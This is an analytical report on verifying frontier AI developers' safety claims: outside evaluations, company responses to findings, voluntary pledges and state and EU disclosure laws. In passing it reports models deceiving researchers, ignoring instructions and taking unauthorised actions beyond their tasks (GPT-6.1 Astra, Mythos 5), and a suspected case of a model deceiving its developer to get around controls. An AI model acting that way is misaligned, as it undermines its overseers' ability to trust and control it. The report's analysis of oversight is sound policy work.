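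METR can do least about the objection about power. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had dropped the check but could not insist on finishing it.

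## Whether outside findings change what companies do

Most outside evaluators, like METR at Anthropic, can publish a finding but can't make the developer act on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often developers act on such findings. Casper has also argued that evaluators need deeper access to models, so he came to the question with a known view.

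### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, then narrowed them down.

| Group | Findings | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Every distinct finding about a frontier model |
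| Adverse findings | 211 (19% of all findings) | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may indicate a credible safety hazard |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 (85% of adverse findings) | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| With a documented company response | 25 (14% of significant-risk findings) | Findings that the company publicly answered with a specific and proportionate measure |
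| Without one | 154 (86% of significant-risk findings) | The rest |

The step from 1,120 to 211 removes the most. It excludes reassuring results, which need no response, and weaknesses not tied to a particular model, which give no particular company anything to fix. The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. Companies can hardly object to that standard, but it leaves out harms the frameworks don't cover, so 211 is not a count of everything outsiders found wrong.

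The researchers set the significant-risk criteria in advance, so they could not adjust them after seeing which findings companies had answered. The criteria also make little difference to the result. Even if companies had properly answered all 32 adverse findings that did not meet the criteria, 73% of the 211 adverse findings would still have no documented response.

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the outside finding.

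The Belfer Center researchers also looked for uptake by policymakers and found it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. Governments usually announce binding rules, so the lack of a public record is stronger evidence of inaction by policymakers than by companies, although officials can still act on private advice.

### How the coding would treat one finding

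In the example of Larch, the invented developer, a government institute found that Larch's model clearly helped people with no laboratory training work out why an experiment had failed. This is a measured result about a named model, so it would count as adverse if Larch's safety framework covers biological weapons. If the help was also substantial enough to meet the significant-risk criteria, the coding would depend on what Larch did and what it wrote about it.

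| What Larch does | What Larch writes | Documented response? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter that blocks such questions | "We added this filter because of the institute's finding." | Yes |
| Adds the same filter | "This version has stronger biology safeguards." | No, because Larch doesn't credit the finding |
| Adds the same filter | Nothing | No |
| Nothing | "We thank the institute and are studying its results." | No, because Larch has changed nothing |
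| Forbids dangerous experiments in its terms of use | "We updated our terms after the institute's test." | Probably not, because the measure is weak for the risk |

The public is equally safe in the first three cases, but only one of them counts as a response. Careful coders could disagree about the last case because it depends on what they consider proportionate. The definition also doesn't require anyone to test the filter, so Larch's statement would meet it even if the filter failed on its first day. Even the 25 documented responses are therefore largely self-reported evidence.

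### What a missing response means

The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that, "based on available information", there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify. This doesn't answer the question in their title, and the 86% can't be read as the share of findings that companies ignored.

Companies publicly credited outsiders when fixing 25 of the 179 findings, but this count doesn't show whether they ignored the rest or fixed them without giving credit. If they always credit outsiders, they acted on only those 25, or 14%. If they do so half the time, they acted on about 50, and if they do so a quarter of the time, about 100. If they credit outsiders for only one fix in seven, they could have fixed all 179.

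Companies have several reasons to keep quiet about a fix. Describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. A company may have found the same flaw itself and see no reason to credit anyone else, or it may replace the flawed model a month later. Some flaws can't be fully fixed, because a developer can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Companies may also have little time to respond before researchers publish. They had less than four months for a finding from August 2026.

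There is also good reason to doubt that most of the fixes are secret. Once an outsider has published a flaw, the company has already been embarrassed, and announcing a fix would help repair its reputation. Silence about a published flaw is therefore better evidence that the company has done nothing than silence about a flaw nobody else knows of. But it is still weak evidence about any single finding, especially when publicity could help an attacker.

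The sample is also limited to published findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because the companies worry about trade secrets. The unpublished findings could include many problems that developers fixed before launch, which would make the true response rate higher than the sample's. They could also include problems that developers preferred to hide.

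The 86% rate also combines contracted testers with independent ones. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats the two groups separately. A contractor can report a flaw privately while the developer is working on the model. An independent researcher often finds a flaw after release, but can react quickly to new problems and has no client to please. Separate response rates for the two groups would show whether publicity or a working relationship does more to get a flaw fixed.

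### Changes that companies have documented

OpenAI has credited the British and American institutes with improving its systems, but readers can't check this without knowing which finding led to which change.

OpenAI was more specific about the outside review of gpt-oss and recorded what it did with the assessors' suggestions, but these concerned its testing procedure. A developer gives up less by improving a procedure than by restricting a product, so this is a good example of how to answer outsiders but weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a finding that required it to give up more.

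METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring, though some changes were already in progress during the review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the current system.

A change that follows an outside finding may have had another cause. The UK AISI found Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5.1 later behaved much better in Anthropic's simulations, but Anthropic may have started working on the improvement before it heard from AISI. It is also debatable whether the change was proportionate to the finding, since the new model still did something severely harmful in nearly a third of the runs designed to test for it.

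Outsiders can also ask a company to improve its evidence rather than its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reword and enlarge its staff survey and report other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. If Anthropic published its next survey in full, anyone could see whether it had followed the survey advice. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so this criticism would probably not count as a safety hazard under the Belfer Center's definition, and a company could follow a lot of advice like this without improving its score.

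### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Outside testers have often gotten access to models late, as Apollo Research points out. A company that learns of a problem shortly before release can add a filter or limit who gets access, but it can't retrain the model without delaying the launch. Its own staff can find problems much earlier, and they work for the people who decide whether to release the model.

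OpenAI's internal tests led to a bigger decision than any of the changes above. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned an October launch, and people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *The New York Times* also reported that the model had missed safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

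Anyone can verify that OpenAI did not put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale in October, but the reason is harder to check. Two newspapers can confirm that people at OpenAI gave the same explanation, but that isn't a second measurement of the model. To judge the decision, an outsider would need the test results, the standard OpenAI had written before the tests, and the scores of models it released. Without these, nobody outside can tell whether the model was unusually bad or OpenAI had become stricter.

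OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) suggests what such evidence might look like. The company uses fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses each method's limits. Knowing the methods helps a reader judge results but is not a substitute for them.

The safety explanation is probably true, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a flaw in a model it was about to sell. But the decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems, because the company still had new products to offer. According to Gangwar, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before. OpenAI could also expect some credit for its caution.

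A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring. An outsider would need access to OpenAI's systems to learn whether staff used GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's first embedded assessments began only in November.

One decision can't show how often internal findings lead to action. The Belfer Center study counted 25 responses to 179 published findings, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many serious problems its staff have found or how many models it released despite them. The public is also more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a warning that managers overruled.

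### A record that would settle it

With a public record of what happened to each finding, readers could answer much of the question that the Belfer Center's count leaves open. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal from researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions. Outside users would report flaws in AI systems through a common process, which would also track whether and how developers addressed them. The researchers modeled the proposal on the work of "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws so they can be fixed.

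For Larch, such a record would need the date of the institute's report, the version of the model it tested, and whether Larch already knew of the problem. Larch would add its answer and the date of any fix. The institute would then repeat its test. If 40 of its 100 dangerous questions got past the safeguard before the fix and three did afterwards, it would clearly have improved. The institute should also use some new questions, because Larch might have blocked only the old ones.

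The repeated test would show whether Larch had dealt with the problem, and the dates would help show whether it acted because of the institute's finding. Neither has to reveal how the filter works, since an entry could state only that Larch made a change and that the institute confirmed its effect. Larch's claim that it already knew about the problem would be the hardest to check, because someone would have to see its internal records.

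### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers act more consistently on what outsiders find. Existing American rules offer examples of how such mechanisms work.

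*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. Federal rules entitle inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant to the same access as its regular employees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a legal right to inspect the factories that make food and drugs. METR's access to Anthropic, by contrast, depends on an invitation.

AI developers could be required to respond to outside findings while remaining free to reject them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to say whether it will comply and, if not, why. The board publishes the status of its recommendations. A similar duty for AI developers would replace many of the 154 missing responses with an acceptance, a refusal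 or an argument that the finding was wrong, without giving evaluators power over a release.

Companies' responses to outside findings mean more when a regulator follows up. After a serious violation, the FDA can ask a drug company to explain its corrections and then inspect the factory again. It can also order a food recall if a company won't carry one out voluntarily. In finance, *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, describes a system in which private bodies help set accounting and auditing standards under federal oversight. The regulator that inspects audit firms gives each firm a year to correct weaknesses in its quality controls, and publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to do so. A similar deadline might suit AI flaws, because companies could fix them privately but unfixed flaws would become public.

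Findings about AI are harder to enforce than findings in fields such as nuclear safety. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with its specification, but an AI evaluator may have misunderstood the model or written a confusing test. In the chess experiment with GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions reversed the result. If the law required companies to fix every adverse finding, they would spend time on problems that flawed tests had wrongly reported, whereas a duty to respond would let them dispute a finding in public, where other researchers could judge who was right.

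Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, expects outside testing to achieve little alone. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that it also needs measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant people about failed checks, mandatory fixes and clear responsibilities. She added that outside assessments have repeatedly shown their limits in finance and aviation, two of the industries that advocates of AI oversight want to copy. Rubio-Licht would require labs to make a model safe or not release it if it fails testing. That rule depends on the measurement standards Bogen mentions, because without them a developer and an evaluator could argue indefinitely about whether the model had failed.

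## Voluntary commitments and what outsiders can check

Mandatory fixes would need a law, but governments have more often asked AI developers for voluntary pledges. Four of these cover most of the leading American developers: the White House commitments of 2023, the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. All four mention outside testing, but their wording leaves the companies a lot of choice.

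### The four pledges

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later | 6 | 10 at first |
| Outside testing | Companies test models with help from independent experts | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls work as intended | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
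| Deadlines | None | A published safety framework by February 2025 | None in the text; the companies agreed dates in December | None |
| Who judges compliance | Nobody named | Nobody named | A committee of each company's own board | National authorities, which the text doesn't name |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four. Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the first three but not the Paris Call, and DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none.

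Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. The eight commitments include protecting model weights, reporting each model's capabilities and limitations, and developing ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

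The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) went further by promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised less on outside testing, agreeing only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could therefore comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

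The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 original signatories, four that joined later, and 12 companies with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitment could have prompted at most nine of the 12.

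Nobody is assigned to judge compliance with the Seoul commitments, so disputes about them have no clear way to be settled. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The dates were public, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether an "experimental" release needed a model card on the day it came out.

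The White House accord on "super intelligence" covers AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of controls, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

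The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, intends to review one in every thousand transcripts of its agents' work, and does so. An auditor could truthfully report that this control operates as intended, although Larch leaves 99.9% of them unread. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publication, so the public may not learn what the auditor found.

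The Paris Call is the only one of the four in which signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them. They also plan a public repository. These promises would close part of the verification gap, but they have no dates. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

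Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits all signatories to strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. In the paragraph on developers, however, the companies only "support" independent evaluation where appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that gives testers a week with a model's outputs could argue that a week is its existing practice. It is also unclear which authority would oversee OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, because the United States didn't sign.

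Governments have published different lists of signatories to the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and notes that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch list has three more countries, including the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the areas that urgently need results. Canada's version omits the word from the same sentence, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft.

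### What could verify each promise

The table sorts some representative promises by the evidence that an outsider would need, starting with the easiest to get.

| Promise | Pledge | What could verify it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | A public document | Whether the company follows it |
| Report each model's capabilities and limitations | White House, 2023 | A public document | What the company left out |
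| Hire an outside auditor | Accord | A public document, if the company names the auditor | What the auditor may examine and publish |
| Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | White House, 2023 | A test anyone can run | Whether the mark survives every kind of editing |
| Keep severe risks below set thresholds | Seoul | A test needing special access, such as a version without safeguards | Whether the testers drew out everything the model can do |
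| Be able to shut a model down during training or internal use | Paris | Company records, or a drill that an outsider watches | Whether it would work in a real emergency |
| Monitor models during training | Accord | Company records | What the monitors missed |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House, 2023 | Company records and an authorised attempt to break in | Thefts that nobody noticed |

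Promises to keep model weights secure are the hardest to check. A company whose weights are safe looks the same from outside as one that hasn't noticed a theft, so an outsider has to check from inside the company or trust someone who has.

Outsiders may be unable to check a commitment even when it includes a specific number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with its work, that it had never received that share. The public had to rely on these accounts because checking them required access to the company's computing records.

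On the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. If the account is right, OpenAI already had staff doing some of the work the accord sets out for an internal team, and managers didn't act on their concerns. An auditor who checked only whether such a team existed would have missed that failure.

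### Studies that scored compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. The paper turns the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and applies it to what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

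The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The security scores reflect what companies disclosed about protecting their weights, so they don't show whether the 11 companies that disclosed nothing left theirs unprotected. The companies had promised to invest in security, which they could do without describing it. A company with a well-written security page and careless staff could also have scored well. Silence is more informative about the commitment to report a model's capabilities and limitations, because a company that publishes no report has broken that commitment.

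The same caution applies to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), in which Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best practice found in the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%.

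SaferAI's criteria include whether third parties vet a company's test protocols and whether they replicate its evaluations. Vetting can reveal a badly designed test before anyone relies on it, and replication can catch mistakes in running it. A framework that provides for both lets outsiders check the company's later claims, although the score doesn't show whether any replication took place.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. This weakens the strongest Seoul promise, because outsiders can't show that a company has crossed a limit it never stated.

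Both studies scored what companies wrote, without being able to inspect what they did. The scores are still useful because an embedded evaluator or a former employee can later compare a detailed commitment with the company's conduct. That possibility also gives a company that expects to fall short a motive to stay vague, and a low score for vagueness may be the only penalty outsiders can impose on it.

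### Promises that companies changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. An outsider could check the acknowledgement, but the other two conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk.

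Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models, whatever other companies did, if its safety measures weren't ready. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had rivals. Since then, the models had come much closer to the capabilities that would have triggered a pause. A promise that a company keeps only until doing so becomes difficult gives outsiders little assurance, because that is when they most need the company to keep it.

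Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy, and the companies gave reasons for their changes that critics could dispute. But if a company relaxes an internal rule about who may copy its model weights, outsiders may never find out. The 2026 accord creates many more internal rules, since each signatory writes its own standards for its controls. An auditor who reports whether a company met its standards should therefore also report whether the company has lowered them since the last audit.

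### The case for pledges and the case against self-policing

Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to their speed. The six companies signed the accord at a single White House meeting when, as Duball reports, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. A voluntary standard is also easier to update than a statute when models change, and the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly for this purpose. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions open.

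Pledges can also become the basis for laws. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations over time. Legislators in Europe and California have already built on safety frameworks that a few companies first wrote voluntarily. Lawmakers would likewise find it easier to require outside audits after six companies had tried them.

Supporters of the accord differ on whether more needs to follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same phrase. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

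Critics object that the companies are policing themselves, while Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he called the accord morally binding. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody has announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

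A broken public promise can have legal consequences in the United States even without a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with problems from AI. The commission would also need evidence that a company had broken a promise, and for promises about security and monitoring, the company holds that evidence.

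Trump justified relying on the companies by saying that their models are very complex and that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. That fairly described most outside testing in September. His argument is less persuasive since METR's work at Anthropic, where a small team with good access corrected the impression left by the company's public report.

A week before the accord, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven weeks later, the Paris Call cited that appeal as part of the groundwork for cooperation. The testing in the Paris Call is voluntary, and the companies that signed it alongside governments may not have done so otherwise.

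### The accord since September

The first steps after the signing were administrative. The White House task force on AI, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, after the task force met with the companies, the White House published dates for the commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates and names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

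| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying |

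The dates mainly make the accord's public steps easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has announced a roadmap and whether it has hired an auditor, if it names one, but not whether its internal standards are strict. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing what it will be measuring the company against. The companies have promised only to aim for the board meeting date.

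The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues for rules governing auditors, partly so that firms that do the work properly don't lose business to firms that don't. Careful auditors would profit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because each company chooses its own auditor and could look for one that offers an easy audit.

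Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on their premises, but the accord didn't prompt Anthropic's arrangement, since Amodei had committed to it 17 days before signing. It's also unclear whether this work would count as the audit. METR's reports on Anthropic cover the pace of research and the company's arguments about risk, while the accord's audit would check whether controls and monitoring work. METR came closer to that in October, when it reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps.

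Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still have no audit results to show even its own board at the end of January.

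## What laws require companies to disclose and who may verify it

The White House accord sets no penalty for a broken promise, but a law can. If a company leaves something out of a voluntary system card, readers can't tell whether it had anything to report. A law can list what the document must contain, which makes an omission a violation. It can also forbid misleading statements and let an authority ask for more documents or test the model itself. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have used these tools to different degrees, but all still rely heavily on what the company writes.

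### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. Another of the ten is the use of third parties to assess risks, but the company only has to describe its approach, so it could apparently write that it uses none. A company can drop a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

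When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers should therefore no longer have to guess whether outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the company to name these evaluators or describe their access.

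Suppose SB 53 covers Larch, the invented developer whose summary of a consultancy's test left out the finding about failed experiments. If Larch's framework called for that test, Larch has to summarise the results, and a summary without that finding could well be misleading. The law therefore makes the omission risky, but everyone who knows about it works for Larch or the consultancy. The state would probably have nothing to investigate unless one of them reported it.

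SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception protects honest mistakes and probably much favourable wording too. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research accurately reported the company's central estimate, although METR thought the statement understated the acceleration. A court might not consider it a statement about catastrophic risk.

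A violation costs a large developer at most $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

The public learns least about models that a company uses but hasn't released, because the transparency report is due only when it makes a model available to others. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

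Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

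The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet none of these criteria. It might fit the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge that, and the public could not have requested its report. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

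Because so much is confidential, employees are an important check. SB 53 protects those who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, and METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees.

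### "Trust but verify" in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims.

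As written, SB 53 equips California much better to receive safety evidence than to check it. No clause authorizes officials to test a model or requires a company to hire someone who can. An earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without such audits, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

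Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and say California needs stronger institutions for evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. They also consider basic questions unresolved, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their account is well informed but comes from people close to the law. Singer helped write the 2025 California report that first set out the approach, and contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

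California has begun to prepare for outside verification. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

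### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The main difference is the regulator, New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department could probably ask companies for more detail without waiting for the legislature.

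Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that California and New York do not have (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

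*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the Illinois auditor checks whether a company meets its own standards. The auditor can't object that a standard is too weak, which is also a weakness of the White House accord. The audit is still valuable because readers of a published framework can't tell whether the company follows it. But if the auditor has to assume that the company's records are genuine, the audit would reach only the lowest of the levels described earlier.

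### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator far more power to check a company's claims. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Act doesn't require outside testing, but companies can show that they comply with it by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models, with two exceptions. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through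 a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions leave much to the developer's judgment. The developer itself compares the new model with the earlier one, much as Anthropic did when it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below a weapons threshold partly because it was similar to Mythos 5.1. A shortage of evaluators is also a legitimate reason to go without one. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show by other means that they comply with the Act.

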